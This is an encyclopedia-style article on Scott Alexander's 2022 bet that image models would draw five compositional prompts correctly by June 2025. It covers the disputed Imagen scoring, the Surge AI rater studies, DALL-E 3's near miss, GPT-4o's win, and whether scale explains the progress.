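# Scott Alexander's 2022 bet on whether image models would master compositional prompts

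## How the bet arose and what its terms were

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet one of his readers $100 that within three years an image model would draw complicated scenes correctly. An image model is an AI system that produces pictures from a written description, called a prompt. The reader, who went by Vitor, thought the models of the time had a flaw that ordinary improvement would not fix. Alexander wrote five test prompts into the terms, which set a deadline of 1 June 2025. He announced in September 2022 that he had won, retracted the claim after paid raters disagreed with him, and won in 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

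The defect concerned compositionality, which means building or understanding a whole from its parts and the relations between them. "Astronaut rides horse" and "horse rides astronaut" contain the same three words but describe different scenes. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus built his May 2022 essay *Horse rides astronaut* around that pair, because Google's image model Imagen could draw an astronaut riding a horse but failed when users asked for a horse riding an astronaut. A few months later, in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?* (2022), he wrote that compositionality "has always been the touchstone for AI".

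DALL-E 2, the image model that OpenAI announced in April 2022, had the same trouble with much simpler things than horses. Alexander's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* gives the example of a prompt for a green table holding a blue cube, with a red sphere on top of the cube and a yellow pyramid to the right of it. The pictures had cubes and spheres, and red and yellow, and the sphere was on top of the cube more often than chance would explain. But the model could not keep track of how the words related to each other and where everything belonged.

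Part of this failure is in attribute binding, which means attaching a property to the right object, so that the sphere comes out red and the cube blue. *7Bench* (2025), a set of tests for image models, tests the binding of properties including colour, shape and material separately from relations such as "on top of". *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal, Nichol and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper introducing DALL-E 2, reported that the model was worse at binding than GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI model, and illustrated this with a red cube on top of a blue one.

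Outsiders soon found the same thing. In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) generated ten images for each of fourteen deliberately hard prompts. Five prompts produced at least one fully correct image, but none produced ten. They noticed that when a prompt gave an object a feature, the feature usually appeared somewhere in the picture, though not always on that object.

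### The stained-glass post and Vitor's challenge

Alexander ran into the problem while using a friend's access to DALL-E 2 to design window decorations, a twelve-part panel on the virtues of rationality. He described the attempt in a May 2022 post, *A Guide To Asking Robots To Design Stained Glass Windows*. Some windows came out beautifully, but others had errors that he found hard to fix. When he asked for the astronomer Tycho Brahe with a pet moose, Brahe began to look like Santa Claus, and when he changed the moose to a reindeer, Brahe appeared in a red and white cap.

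The stained-glass window for scholarship was among the worst. Alexander wanted it to show Alexandra Elbakyan, who founded the pirate library of scientific papers Sci-Hub, standing in a library with the site's mascot, a raven with a key in its mouth. DALL-E 2 drew a library with a window in it and lost the stained-glass style altogether. None of the ravens had a key in its mouth. When he replaced "library" with "bookshelves", the quality dropped. When he replaced Elbakyan with the mathematician Ada Lovelace, he got lace collars. He concluded that the model could not separate a style from a subject, and that every object in a scene affected everything else in it.

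Alexander expected "a few months of future research" to solve these problems. "My guess is a slightly better language model would solve most of them," he wrote, and he thought being able to show the model example pictures would solve the rest.

In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, Vitor objected that a system would need "an actual internal world model" to handle meaning properly, and called the lack of one "the very heart of the issue". Vitor said language models had the same weakness and did well only on vague requests, such as poems or fanciful stories, where many answers are acceptable. Solving the problem seemed to Vitor "AI-complete". Computer scientists use that term informally, by analogy with the "NP-complete" problems of complexity theory, for a task that requires human-like general intelligence and can't be solved by a simple, specialised method. If Vitor was right, a slightly better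 language model would not come close to solving it.

Vitor also brought up Alexander's 2020 suggestion that language models would reach 100 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) in about two years. Alexander answered that he had called the forecast irresponsible when he made it, and that models with 10 trillion now existed. A commenter replied that those models were not dense networks like OpenAI's, so the count made them look more advanced than they were.

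Alexander then offered to bet $100 that a model would produce a single picture, the woman in the library with the raven, before 2025. He noted that this allowed more time than the few months he had called possible. Vitor accepted but wanted three successes out of five, on prompts of similar complexity that came from different domains and combined their concepts in different ways. This was a sensible change, since a model could get one picture right by luck.

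### The argument from track record

Alexander made the bet with Vitor alone, but his main opponent in the argument that ran alongside it was Marcus, against whom he set out his reasons in *My Bet*. He described a cycle in which a company releases an impressive AI system, and somebody, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at trivial tasks and concludes that those tasks need true intelligence. Within a year or two, a bigger system of the same kind does them, and the critics move on to slightly less trivial tasks.

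To support this, he went back to prompts that Marcus had published in January 2020. GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that continues a user's text, had failed them. Given two trophies on a table and then one more, it had put the total at five. Alexander entered nine of the failed prompts, word for word, into a newer version of its successor, GPT-3, and counted between five and seven correct, depending on how strict the grading was. One doubtful case was "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", which GPT-3 completed with "Spanish". Marcus had wanted "English", but Alexander thought Spanish was a fair guess because Americans do not usually boast to each other of speaking English.

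He did the same with six prompts from a later article, in which Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had collected failures of the original GPT-3. In one prompt, somebody adds a spoonful of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. The original GPT-3 had continued with "You are now dead." The newer version had the drinker take a sip to find out whether the grape juice had ruined the taste. Alexander gave the newer version 4.5 out of six, with the half mark for a prompt about a lawyer who goes to court in a bathing suit. In the GPT-2 re-test, he had also tried similar prompts of his own, in case OpenAI had taught the model Marcus's examples, and found no sign of that.

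Alexander acknowledged that Marcus might be right that humans have some kind of intelligence that the GPT models will never have, but argued that none of Marcus's examples had identified it. Extrapolating from the past, he expected that a successor to DALL-E 2 that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" would solve all of these problems.

This is an application of the scaling hypothesis, the view that larger models, with more training data and computing power, will keep gaining abilities without fundamentally new methods. Alexander linked to the pseudonymous writer Gwern on the subject. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* suggests why it might be true. A small network with little data can rely on memorised fragments and superficial regularities. As the data grow, memorising every sum on the internet takes more capacity than learning to add, so training comes to favour the general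 rule. Similarly, a large enough image model might learn what "on top of" means because this takes less capacity than storing examples of things on top of other things.

Davis and Marcus replied almost at once with *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, dated 7 June 2022. They ran nearly all of their old test set through the newer GPT-3, including the prompts that the original had got right. By their count, the success rate rose from 45 per cent in 2020 (71 of 157 tests) to 50 per cent (40 of 80). Some answers had got worse. For example, the 2020 model correctly answered that if six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, there are seven, but the 2022 model answered five. Davis and Marcus wrote that Alexander, by re-testing only past failures, "could only detect improvement, not deterioration".

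The objection is sound, and there is a further reason for it. GPT-3's answers are partly random, so anyone who re-runs only its failures will see some of them become successes even if the model has not changed. Six prompts are too few to distinguish this effect from progress. The fuller test does not show much either, because a difference of five percentage points could easily be due to chance in samples of this size. Davis and Marcus also marked strictly. In one prompt, a restaurant had forgotten the soup spoon. GPT-3 sensibly told the diner to ask for one, but they failed the answer because it added that a fork might do. They also agreed that the newer model gave fewer bizarre answers and stayed on topic better.

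Marcus's own reply, *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, focused instead on whether the general weaknesses remained, such as those in physical reasoning or in keeping track of objects and people. He saw no sign that anyone had solved them, though he granted that GPT-3 was a real improvement on GPT-2 and that some of his examples no longer made the model fail. For all he knew, the companies had added his examples to their secret training data. He also offered Alexander a separate bet, on GPT-4. Marcus is surely right that a model can pass any list of examples and still have the weakness. But he named no result that would show physical reasoning to be fixed, whereas Alexander and Vitor had agreed on a pass mark.

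### The five prompts and the terms

Alexander set out the prompts and the rules in a comment. Each prompt combined an artistic style with a scene:

1. In stained glass, a woman standing in a library, on her shoulder a raven with a key in its mouth
2. In oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat
3. As digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
4. Rendered in 3D, an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
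5. In pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

On 1 June 2025, Alexander and Vitor would give these prompts to the best image model available, as chosen by Alexander. If neither had access to it, they could ask someone who did. The model would produce ten images per prompt, as DALL-E 2 did. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was "correct in every particular". Otherwise Vitor would win. The loser would pay $100, and Alexander would announce the result on his blog either way. If they disagreed about the result, Gwern would judge, with someone called Cassander as backup. If nobody could get them access, they would look at the developers' public demonstrations, and the loser would pay only if both agreed that one of them was obviously right.

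The data-labelling company Surge AI, whose raters later scored the images, said in a 2022 post that Alexander had won $3,000, but didn't explain the figure. Alexander's original comment and his account of the settlement three years later both give the amount as $100, so the larger figure is probably a mistake.

DALL-E 2 passed none of the five. It came closest with the farmer, whom it placed in front of the cathedral instead of inside it. The fox prompt produced a textbook failure of attribute binding. Alexander recalled in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) that the astronaut wore the lipstick instead of the fox.

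Allowing ten images per prompt made the test lenient. A model that draws a scene correctly in one image out of ten on average has about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of producing at least one correct image in a batch of ten. If it is equally unreliable on all five prompts, and each image is an independent draw, it will pass three or more of them about 77 per cent of the time. Marcus and colleagues had already remarked in April that the best image out of ten is a fair measure for a graphic artist who wants options, but much too weak for safety-critical uses. Alexander and Vitor were betting on whether a model could produce such scenes at all. They also set no condition on how the model worked, so Alexander could have won with either a bigger DALL-E or a system built on entirely new principles.

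### What the wording left open

The prompts are grammatically ambiguous about whether the man or the cat wears the hat, and whether the astronaut or the fox wears the lipstick. A reader commenting on the original terms pointed this out and asked whether Alexander and Vitor would accept the unintended readings. Another reader, in a later thread on Astral Codex Ten, compared the prompts to the old joke about shooting an elephant "wearing my pajamas". Alexander meant the cat and the fox. Those scenes are useful tests because they are less likely, and a model that merely draws what usually goes together will put the hat on the man. But a model that understood English perfectly might do the same, so a man in a top hat is weaker evidence of failure than a blue sphere drawn from a prompt for a red one.

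The phrase "correct in every particular" is hard to apply, though it sounds strict. A farmer can look like anybody, but if nothing in the picture suggests farming, the word "farmer" has had no effect on it. Readers argued over how farmer-like a farmer had to be, and whether a bell-shaped object near the llama's back was a bell on its tail. Style is a similar problem, because the rule required the "scene" to be correct, and a picture can show the right scene in the wrong medium.

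The terms also did not settle whether anyone could change the prompts, even though rewording can turn a failure into a success. Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, had got Imagen to draw a horse riding an astronaut by finding the right phrasing. Marcus took this as evidence against the model, arguing that if it could draw the scene from one description but not from another sensible one, it did not understand the second. Alexander's promise to use "the following prompts" seems to rule out rewording, but the terms did not cover models that refused to draw people. When he encountered one, he replaced the people with robots, which some readers thought made the hat and lipstick prompts easier.

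## Alexander's scoring of Imagen and the rater studies that contradicted it

In the summer of 2022 Google had two image models, Imagen and Parti, that looked more capable than DALL-E 2, but outsiders couldn't use them. Alexander asked around until a Google employee got permission to run the five prompts on both. Other contacts helped him test Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's newly announced image model. In September Alexander reported that Imagen scored three out of five, Parti scored two, and Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 scored zero. He forgot to test Midjourney, another new model, but one of its subscribers reported in the comments that it failed every prompt.

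Alexander needed three successes, so he announced that he had won his three-year bet in three months. He added that a good enough model had probably existed before he made the bet, since Google had announced Imagen in May.

Alexander passed Imagen on the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen would not draw people, so he had asked for robots instead. The basketball was the most doubtful pass, because the best picture showed a robot in a little hat, with nothing else to suggest farming. He accepted it because he thought the robot requirement had got in the way, and that Imagen would have drawn a farmer if he had asked only for a farmer. That may be true, but it bases the pass on a picture Imagen didn't draw.

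Elsewhere he graded strictly. Parti drew a third prompt correctly on its eleventh attempt, one more than the rule allowed, and he did not count it, although it would have given him a second winning model. He also failed Imagen on the raven and fox prompts, though he noted that it had at least made the whole raven picture look like stained glass. A bettor grading his own bet has no motive to invent fails, so those are good evidence, but somebody else needs to check his passes. Imagen had only two passes without the farmer prompt.

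### Robots in place of people

Google had blocked Imagen from drawing the human form as a safety measure, and even when the prompts used robots instead, its filters flagged a surprising number of harmless requests. In his 2025 account, Alexander wrote that he and Vitor had agreed robots could stand in for people. If so, they probably agreed to it afterwards, because in 2022 he called the robot requirement "not-in-the-original-bet" and his readers were still arguing about it.

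Their main objection was that the swap changed how hard the prompts were. A top hat goes more naturally with a man than with a robot, so a model given a robot and a cat may put the hat on the cat without having understood the sentence. The swap probably made the farmer prompt harder, because there are few pictures of robot farmers to learn from. One reader thought the word "robot" had led the model to ignore "farmer".

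Some readers of Astral Codex Ten tested the effect of replacing the man with a robot. One used DALL-E mini, a small free model unrelated to the ones in the bet, and split the cat prompt into three short sentences to make clear who wore the hat. With a robot in the factory, two of nine images were correct, and in two others the robot wore the hat. With a man in the factory, the man wore the hat in all nine. Another reader gave the robot version to DALL-E 2 and got eight images, all with the hat on the robot. So the swap can matter a great deal, but it was not enough for DALL-E 2 to get the prompt right. Imagen's cat was an improvement over DALL-E 2's on the same prompt, but we can't tell from these tests whether Imagen would have succeeded on the original version with a man.

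Readers also disputed what the pictures showed. The supposed bell was a small shape near the llama's rump, and the rider seemed to be holding something more like a bell. The llama also looked partly robotic, which is the kind of leakage between objects that had started the argument. One reader proposed that Alexander use the first round only to choose the best model, then run the prompts again on that model alone. This would have been a fairer test, because the highest of several scores is probably due in part to luck.

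A commenter writing as the other party to the bet, presumably Vitor, rejected both the farmer and the llama. The commenter had some sympathy for the robot swap but doubted that it was neutral, and suggested agreeing on new prompts. The commenter also regretted accepting a rule that needed only one good image in ten. The pictures had shifted the commenter's expectations "a fair ammount", but not their fundamental view. They were "not conceding just yet", but felt this was only "dragging out the inevitable for a few months".

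Hardly anyone in the thread expected Alexander to lose the bet in the end. Someone who signed as Emad from Stability AI, presumably its founder Emad Mostaque, forecast five out of five within three to six months, given larger models. The better of the two models Surge AI tested sixteen months later scored two out of five.

### Marcus's complaint about access

Marcus objected to how Google had controlled access to Imagen. He had repeatedly asked Google to let scientists examine the model, and Google had not answered. Tristan Thrush, lead author on a compositionality test called Winoground, had publicly offered to help Google run it on Imagen, and had heard nothing for almost four months when Alexander's results appeared. Marcus wrote that Google had "granted exclusive access to a friendly journalist and got him excited". He guessed that Google had tried Winoground privately, failed, and kept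 quiet about it.

In *Open Thread 242*, Alexander replied that Google had not "snookered" him and that any fault was his own. He had gone around "begging for someone to run my prompts", and the employee who agreed had asked for permission and run them exactly as written. Google had sent ten images per prompt. Alexander had published four for each and said the other six would not change much. He insisted on this because he was grateful that Google sometimes granted requests from amateurs, and he feared that accusations of deceit would end this. He accepted that Marcus had made some sensible points about how little five examples can prove.

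Alexander is the better witness to how the test came about, and Marcus offered no evidence for a publicity plan or for his guess about Winoground. But his complaint doesn't depend on a plan. Google's managers approved an informal test by a blogger who expected AI to do well, while requests from Marcus, a prominent critic, and Thrush, whose test was much larger, went unanswered. When Alexander explained on Twitter that a reader at Google had merely asked to try the prompts for him, Marcus pointed out that he and Thrush had not received "the same courtesy". As a result, nobody outside Google could generate new images from Imagen to check the score, and critics could only re-examine the pictures Alexander had posted.

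### Ten raters and three other tests

Edwin Chen, who runs Surge AI, had ten of the company's workers judge whether each posted picture accurately represented its prompt. Nine said the best cat picture did, while the tenth thought it looked like neither an oil painting nor a factory. Two other cat pictures got seven yes votes each.

The panel split five to five on the best llama image. Those who rejected it were unsure whether the globe at the llama's rump was a bell or whether it was attached to the llama, and some thought the rider looked more like a teenager than a child. The images for the other three prompts clearly failed. The raven was not on the robot's shoulder and had no key in its mouth. Nobody could see lipstick on a fox. Nobody saw a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange. Surge AI concluded that only the cat had clearly passed and that the bet should stay open, though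 it expected models to get all five prompts right soon.

The tie over the llama doesn't change the outcome, because a pass there would have brought Imagen only to two, and Alexander needed the farmer as well to win. The panel saw lower-resolution pictures than he did, which might have hidden some of the fox's lipstick, but he had failed Imagen on that prompt himself. Surge compared only Imagen and DALL-E 2, so his scores for Parti had no such check.

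The bet was about whether pictures matched their prompts, and raters who have read the prompt can judge that directly. Using a panel also shows how much the answer depends on who is judging, as it did with the llama. But people who know what a picture should contain tend to find it there, so Surge also showed workers the images without the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts.

The guesses were much less favorable to Imagen. Guessers thought the robot and cat were on a stage or a countertop, and one worker described a "wise, blue, old retro bot" at a talent show with a top-hatted feline sidekick. They put the llama's bell around its neck or on its snout. They thought the object meant to be the raven's key was a cane or an umbrella in the robot's hand. No one mentioned a farmer or a cathedral. On this evidence, even the cat image would have failed because it lacked a factory, although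 most of the raters who had read the word "factory" thought they saw one.

Asking people to guess what a picture shows is too harsh a test to settle the bet. People leave things out when they describe a picture, so nobody mentioning that the robot was looking at the cat is weaker evidence of failure than several people mistaking the key for something else. For comparison, Surge had its workers draw robot farmers holding red basketballs in cathedrals, and invited readers to judge whether these drawings fit the prompt more obviously than Imagen's pictures did.

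In the last part of the study, 20 raters compared Imagen's pictures with DALL-E 2's on a five-point scale, without knowing which model had made which. They preferred Imagen for the raven, the llama and, narrowly, the cat, and DALL-E 2 for the fox and, narrowly, the farmer. This is odd, given that Alexander had scored Imagen at three and DALL-E 2 at zero. According to the raters' comments, some of DALL-E 2's foxes wore lipstick, though in other images the astronaut wore it. They also noted that its farmer pictures at least had plants in the background.

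However, a comparison like this gives partial credit, which the pass rule did not. One rater slightly preferred DALL-E 2 on the cat prompt because its factories and oil paint were more convincing, even though the hat was on the robot. The comparison therefore shows that Imagen's advantage was uneven and that a reader looking only at Alexander's scores would have overestimated it, but not that DALL-E 2 was as close to winning as Imagen.

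Alexander withdrew his claim in Open Thread 245, the third weekly open thread after his reply to Marcus. He wrote that most of the people surveyed thought one or two prompts had passed, whereas he had counted three. He apologised to Vitor, added the episode to his blog's list of mistakes, and said he would return to the question by the end of 2025.

### The forecasts for 2023 and Chen's second test

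Alexander also included the bet in a forecasting contest for the coming year. One of the 50 questions in Metaculus' *ACX 2023 Prediction Contest* (2022) was whether an image model would win the bet during 2023 "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction", which made Chen the judge of that question. Gwern remained the judge of the bet itself, which ran until June 2025, so Alexander could still win the bet if the contest question resolved against him. Forecasters had to predict both how good the models would be and how strict Chen would be.

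Most forecasters expected a yes. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) drew 85 forecasters and records a community prediction of 90 per cent. The odds were lower on Manifold, where users trade shares in outcomes for play money. In *2023 prediction evaluations*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described accepting a standing offer there to buy "yes" at 71 per cent in February 2023. When he reviewed his trades after the year ended, but before Chen's verdict, the price was 62 per cent. Alexander later quoted the same figure as the view of "prediction markets", but it fits only Manifold. The Metaculus forecast was considerably higher, and so further from the eventual result.

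Mowshowitz had bet against a win because of the judge. He agreed with Chen that Imagen had not won, because the raven was on the head instead of the shoulder. But he thought Chen was in effect judging whether people could work out the prompt from the picture more than whether the picture matched the prompt, which he called "two very different standards." This is a little unfair to the 2022 study, whose verdict came from raters who could see the prompt, but it was a good guess about how Chen would handle a close call.

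On 8 January 2024, Chen published *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*. He generated ten images per prompt with each of two models, Midjourney and OpenAI's new DALL-E 3, and had five raters judge them. DALL-E 3 could draw people, so this time the prompts did not need to replace them with robots. None of Midjourney's 50 images passed. Several merged the astronaut with the fox or the man with the cat, and one farm scene had a basketball in place of the sun. DALL-E 3 passed two prompts, one short of a win.

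| Prompt | Imagen, graded by Alexander (2022) | Imagen, graded by Surge's raters (2022) | DALL-E 3, graded by Surge's raters (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven with key | Fail | Fail | 0 of 10 images |
| Cat in top hat | Pass | Pass: 9 of 10 raters accepted the best image | 9 of 10 images |
| Llama with bell | Pass | Tied: 5 of 10 raters accepted the best image | 0 of 10 images |
| Fox in lipstick | Fail | Fail | 0 of 10 images |
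| Farmer with basketball | Pass | Fail | 2 of 10 images |
| Prompts passed | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The raven and llama images clearly failed, since no raven had a key anywhere on it and no llama had a bell near its tail. The result therefore depended on the fox, where two images nearly passed. Chen expected disagreement about these two, so he showed them, without the prompt, to workers who write detailed image descriptions for a living. One worker described the first fox as "wearing red lipstick" but floating in front of the astronaut rather than being held. In the second image the astronaut was clearly holding the fox, but one worker thought the red at its mouth was a cherry and another thought it was the fox's tongue.

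Here the blind descriptions are more useful than they were in 2022. If someone who has never seen the prompt reports lipstick on a fox, the lipstick must be fairly clear, and the same goes for the astronaut's grip in the second picture. DALL-E 3 could evidently draw each element, but it had not put both in one image, as the bet required. Chen failed both pictures, which seems right for the first. The second is harder to judge, because someone who knows the lipstick is meant to be there would still recognize it if it were smeared or badly drawn. Chen reported only the verdicts this time, not the raters' individual votes, so it is unclear how close the panel came to passing the second picture.

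Luck may also have played a part. Even if DALL-E 3 could draw the fox correctly one time in ten, it had about a one-in-three chance of failing all ten attempts. Mowshowitz had run a rougher test, with two images per prompt. His results followed much the same pattern as Chen's, with one clear pass, one that could go either way, one failure that more attempts might fix, and two that looked hopeless.

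Chen had a commercial interest in the subject, though not in either side of the bet. Surge sells human evaluation to AI companies, and he described it in the study as the largest business of its kind. The version on the company's website ends with an advertisement for its labelling workforce. A finding that models still make mistakes which only careful human raters catch is good publicity for Surge. But Chen printed samples of the images, so readers could see that the llamas had no bells on their tails, and both studies included a prediction that Alexander would soon win. Chen's commercial interest is a reason to examine the borderline fox result closely, but it has little bearing on the other results.

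Traders who had bet on a win were furious. Alexander quotes one who asked "Are you kidding me?" and another who called Chen an asshole. Alexander took the decision calmly, telling readers in *Open Thread 311* that many people had thought the latest models had won the bet for him, but that Chen had tested them and found them "not quite there".

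## The 2025 result, the settlement and what had changed in the models

Chen's January 2024 test left Alexander one prompt short of winning, and Google's Imagen 3 probably did well enough to win before the end of that year. Someone on a podcast's Discord server was the first to report, in September, that Imagen had passed. Alexander could do little with the report because the person had not posted the pictures and was unsure of the details.

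In December 2024 a member of the forum LessWrong posted a full set of results from Imagen 3 and counted four passes out of five. The stained-glass raven failed, with several mistakes in the composition. The tester tried the same prompt on Sora, OpenAI's video model, and it failed there too. Imagen 3 produced four images at a time, minus one or two that Google's filter blocked, and the tester stopped there instead of generating ten. Stopping early could only have lowered the score, since a prompt that passes within four images also passes within ten.

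Alexander himself counted three successes for Imagen 3. He agreed that the cat, the llama and the farmer passed, but he saw no lipstick on the fox. He failed the raven picture because it wasn't stained glass.

Either score would have met the pass rule, but no independent grader confirmed it. Alexander tried to reach Chen and got no reply. The result calls for some caution because the cat, llama and farmer prompts are the same three on which Alexander had passed the original Imagen in 2022, when the raters accepted only the cat. But this time somebody outside the bet had passed all three before he did, and had found a bell on the tail in three of the four llama pictures. In 2022, the closest thing to a bell was a single doubtful globe. Imagen 3 would probably have won the bet, but the terms called for a test on 1 June 2025, so Alexander waited until then.

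### GPT-4o and the colour of the basketball

On 1 June a reader gave the prompts to GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that by then generated images in ChatGPT. Alexander scored the results five out of five and wrote that each picture was a first attempt. The styles also matched the prompts much more closely. He now thought the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which had got some prompts right "by coincidence".

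Getting all five prompts right on the first attempt is much harder than what the bet required. A model that is right one time in ten would probably have won the bet, but it would get all five right on the first attempt only once in 100,000 tries. To have even a one-in-twenty chance of doing so, a model needs an average success rate of about 55 per cent (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). DALL-E 3's rate in Chen's test was 22 per cent (11 of 50 images). The calculation assumes that the reader discarded no earlier attempts, and the only evidence for that is Alexander's word.

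Gwern, the judge named in the terms, agreed that Alexander had "clearly won the bet". He hesitated only over the basketball, because the picture had a yellow tint, which makes red look orange. People allow for the colour of the light when they judge an object's colour, an effect known as colour constancy, so Gwern was "willing to call the ball 'red'".

Some readers were stricter. One would have failed the stained glass because the dark lines representing the metal strips between the panes often didn't meet, and also thought the fox's snout was dubious. Another thought the background of the cat picture looked more like an old boiler room than a factory. A judge who accepted all these complaints, and also called the ball orange, would have passed only the llama picture. But the first reader still gave GPT-4o four out of five, and the second agreed that Alexander had won. The terms also allowed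 nine more attempts at each prompt.

No rater panel judged the 2025 images, so that score was checked less strictly than the scores from 2022 and 2024. Gwern had also seen Alexander's verdict before giving his own. These weaknesses matter less than they would have in 2022, when the whole claim depended on the images of a globe and a robot in a hat, because the 2025 model appeared to pass all five prompts and needed only three.

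Alexander mistakenly writes that GPT-4o came out in May 2025. OpenAI announced the model in May 2024 and showed sample pictures, but did not release the image generation feature until 25 March 2025, the launch date given in its *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison, in a post of the same title (Willison, 2025), noted the delay of more than ten months and pointed out that Google's Gemini had released such a feature first. He also reported on launch day that paying customers could already use OpenAI's feature in ChatGPT. Unless OpenAI improved it in the meantime, those customers had a winning model almost ten weeks before the deadline. The earlier date makes no difference to the settlement, which depended only on what the best model could do on 1 June.

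### Vitor's concession

Alexander ended his victory post by telling Vitor to get in touch and pay the $100. He had gone to Gwern without asking Vitor first, although the terms gave Gwern a role only if Alexander and Vitor disagreed.

Vitor conceded, but complained in the comments about how Alexander had behaved since 2022. That September, Vitor had woken up to hundreds of comments treating the bet as over. Alexander had not checked whether Vitor accepted his grading. Vitor said the reaction at the time had been so mild because it was hard to push back against so many people. That would explain why the commenter who was presumably Vitor rejected two of Imagen's passes, yet wrote of only "dragging out the inevitable". Vitor had expected them to deal with each other as peers, but had come to feel like "just a prop" for producing blog posts.

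Alexander wrote in his account of the settlement that Vitor had agreed robots could stand in for people. Vitor denied this too, and Alexander did not contest the denial. In *Open Thread 390* he acknowledged that, without consulting Vitor, he had "slightly shifted terms to deal with model limitations", claimed victory, retracted the claim, apologised for it and claimed victory again. He called this bad behaviour and apologised. He wrote that his excitement about AI had made him lose sight of the fact that this was "a real bet against a real person".

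Vitor's complaint is slightly overstated in saying that Alexander apologised to famous people in 2022 but never to Vitor, since the retraction did include an apology to Vitor. But Alexander published the retraction, too, without contacting Vitor, and the complaint is mostly about being left out. None of this affects who won, because GPT-4o can draw people, so the final test did not depend on the robots.

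Vitor admitted he had been too pessimistic about progress, "but not by a lot", and thought the five prompts had been a bit too easy. He would have won with a two-year limit, since the best score on record before June 2024 is DALL-E 3's two. He still considered compositionality one of the main struggles for current models.

### Whether size solved the errors

The full title of Alexander's June 2022 post was *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*. The flubs on the five prompts did go away, but it is much less clear that size was the reason, because the models tested also worked differently from the earlier ones.

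Image models generated pictures in two main ways. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture is left. An autoregressive model produces a picture as a sequence of small pieces, predicting each from the prompt and the pieces before it, much as a language model generates a sentence word by word.

| Model | Method | Published size, in parameters | Prompts passed |
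|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 (2022) | Diffusion | About 5.5 billion, not counting CLIP | 0 |
| Imagen (2022) | Diffusion | 3 billion, not counting the text encoder | 1 by Surge's raters, 3 by Alexander |
| Parti (2022) | Autoregressive | Up to 20 billion | 2, by Alexander only |
| DALL-E 3 (2023) | Diffusion | None | 2 |
| Imagen 3 (2024) | Diffusion | None | 3 or 4, unconfirmed |
| GPT-4o (2025) | Autoregressive, perhaps with a diffusion stage | None | 5 |

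DALL-E 2 turned prompts into pictures indirectly, using CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP represents the content of a text or a picture as a list of numbers called an embedding. DALL-E 2 first used the prompt to predict the CLIP embedding of a suitable picture. A diffusion model called the decoder then drew a small picture from that embedding, and two more models enlarged it.

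OpenAI's researchers suspected that the binding errors arose in the embedding. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* describes a test in which they converted existing pictures to embeddings and had the decoder redraw them. The new versions mixed up the colours of two objects or got their relative sizes wrong. The test used no prompts, so misread prompts can't explain these errors. CLIP's training task may be the cause. To pick out the right caption for a picture of a red cube on a blue one, it is usually enough to register cubes, red and blue, since hardly any of the competing captions will describe the same cubes with the colours swapped.

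The decoder also received the words of the prompt directly, through a pathway that the researchers had kept from the older GLIDE model in the hope that it would help with binding, but it helped little. GLIDE had the same 3.5-billion-parameter architecture as the decoder but no CLIP embedding, and it was better at binding than DALL-E 2. So OpenAI had made the system larger and its binding worse, but had gained variety. Raters found DALL-E 2's pictures more diverse than GLIDE's about 70 per cent of the time, though they slightly preferred GLIDE's for matching the caption. At least some of Alexander's trouble with his stained glass therefore came from a design choice, and a bigger DALL-E 2 might have had the same trouble unless a bigger CLIP had learned to bind.

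Imagen did not use the CLIP embedding. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google passed the prompt through T5-XXL, a large language model trained only on text, which Google did not train any further. T5-XXL produced a sequence of embeddings for the prompt instead of a single summary, and the image model could draw on every part of that sequence as it removed the noise.

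The Imagen paper's main finding was that enlarging the language model improved both the quality of the pictures and their match to the prompt much more than enlarging the image model did. This is good evidence for Alexander's May 2022 guess that a better language model would solve most of the problems, but weaker evidence that enlarging any part of the system helps. Imagen's diffusion models had 3 billion parameters in total, fewer than DALL-E 2's decoder alone.

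Saharia and colleagues also compared T5-XXL with CLIP as the text encoder. The two did about equally well on ordinary photo captions. On DrawBench, a set of 200 harder prompts that includes some from Marcus and colleagues, raters preferred the images made with T5-XXL. T5-XXL was larger than CLIP and was also trained on different data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

A further improvement in Imagen had nothing to do with size. At each step, the model predicts the noise in the picture twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and combines the two:

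guided prediction = w × (prediction with prompt) + (1 − w) × (prediction without prompt)

If w is 1, the second term disappears and the model uses its ordinary prediction. If w is 3, the result is the prediction with the prompt plus twice the difference the prompt made, which exaggerates the prompt's influence. Large values of w make pictures match their prompts better but make the colours garish. Google's researchers found a way to limit extreme pixel values at each step, which let them use larger values of w without ruining the picture.

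Even so, raters accepted Imagen's images for only one of the bet's prompts. On everyday photo captions, they had scored its pictures at 91.4 out of 100 for accuracy, against 91.9 for the real photographs. A model can evidently come close to real photographs on scenes where things are in their usual places and still put a llama's bell in the wrong place.

Parti is the clearest test of the effect of size alone. Google trained four versions, from 350 million to 20 billion parameters, and the larger ones produced images that matched their prompts better. Since the basic design stayed the same, the improvement is hard to attribute to anything but size. But even the 20-billion-parameter version was not good enough to win, as Alexander, marking generously, gave it two.

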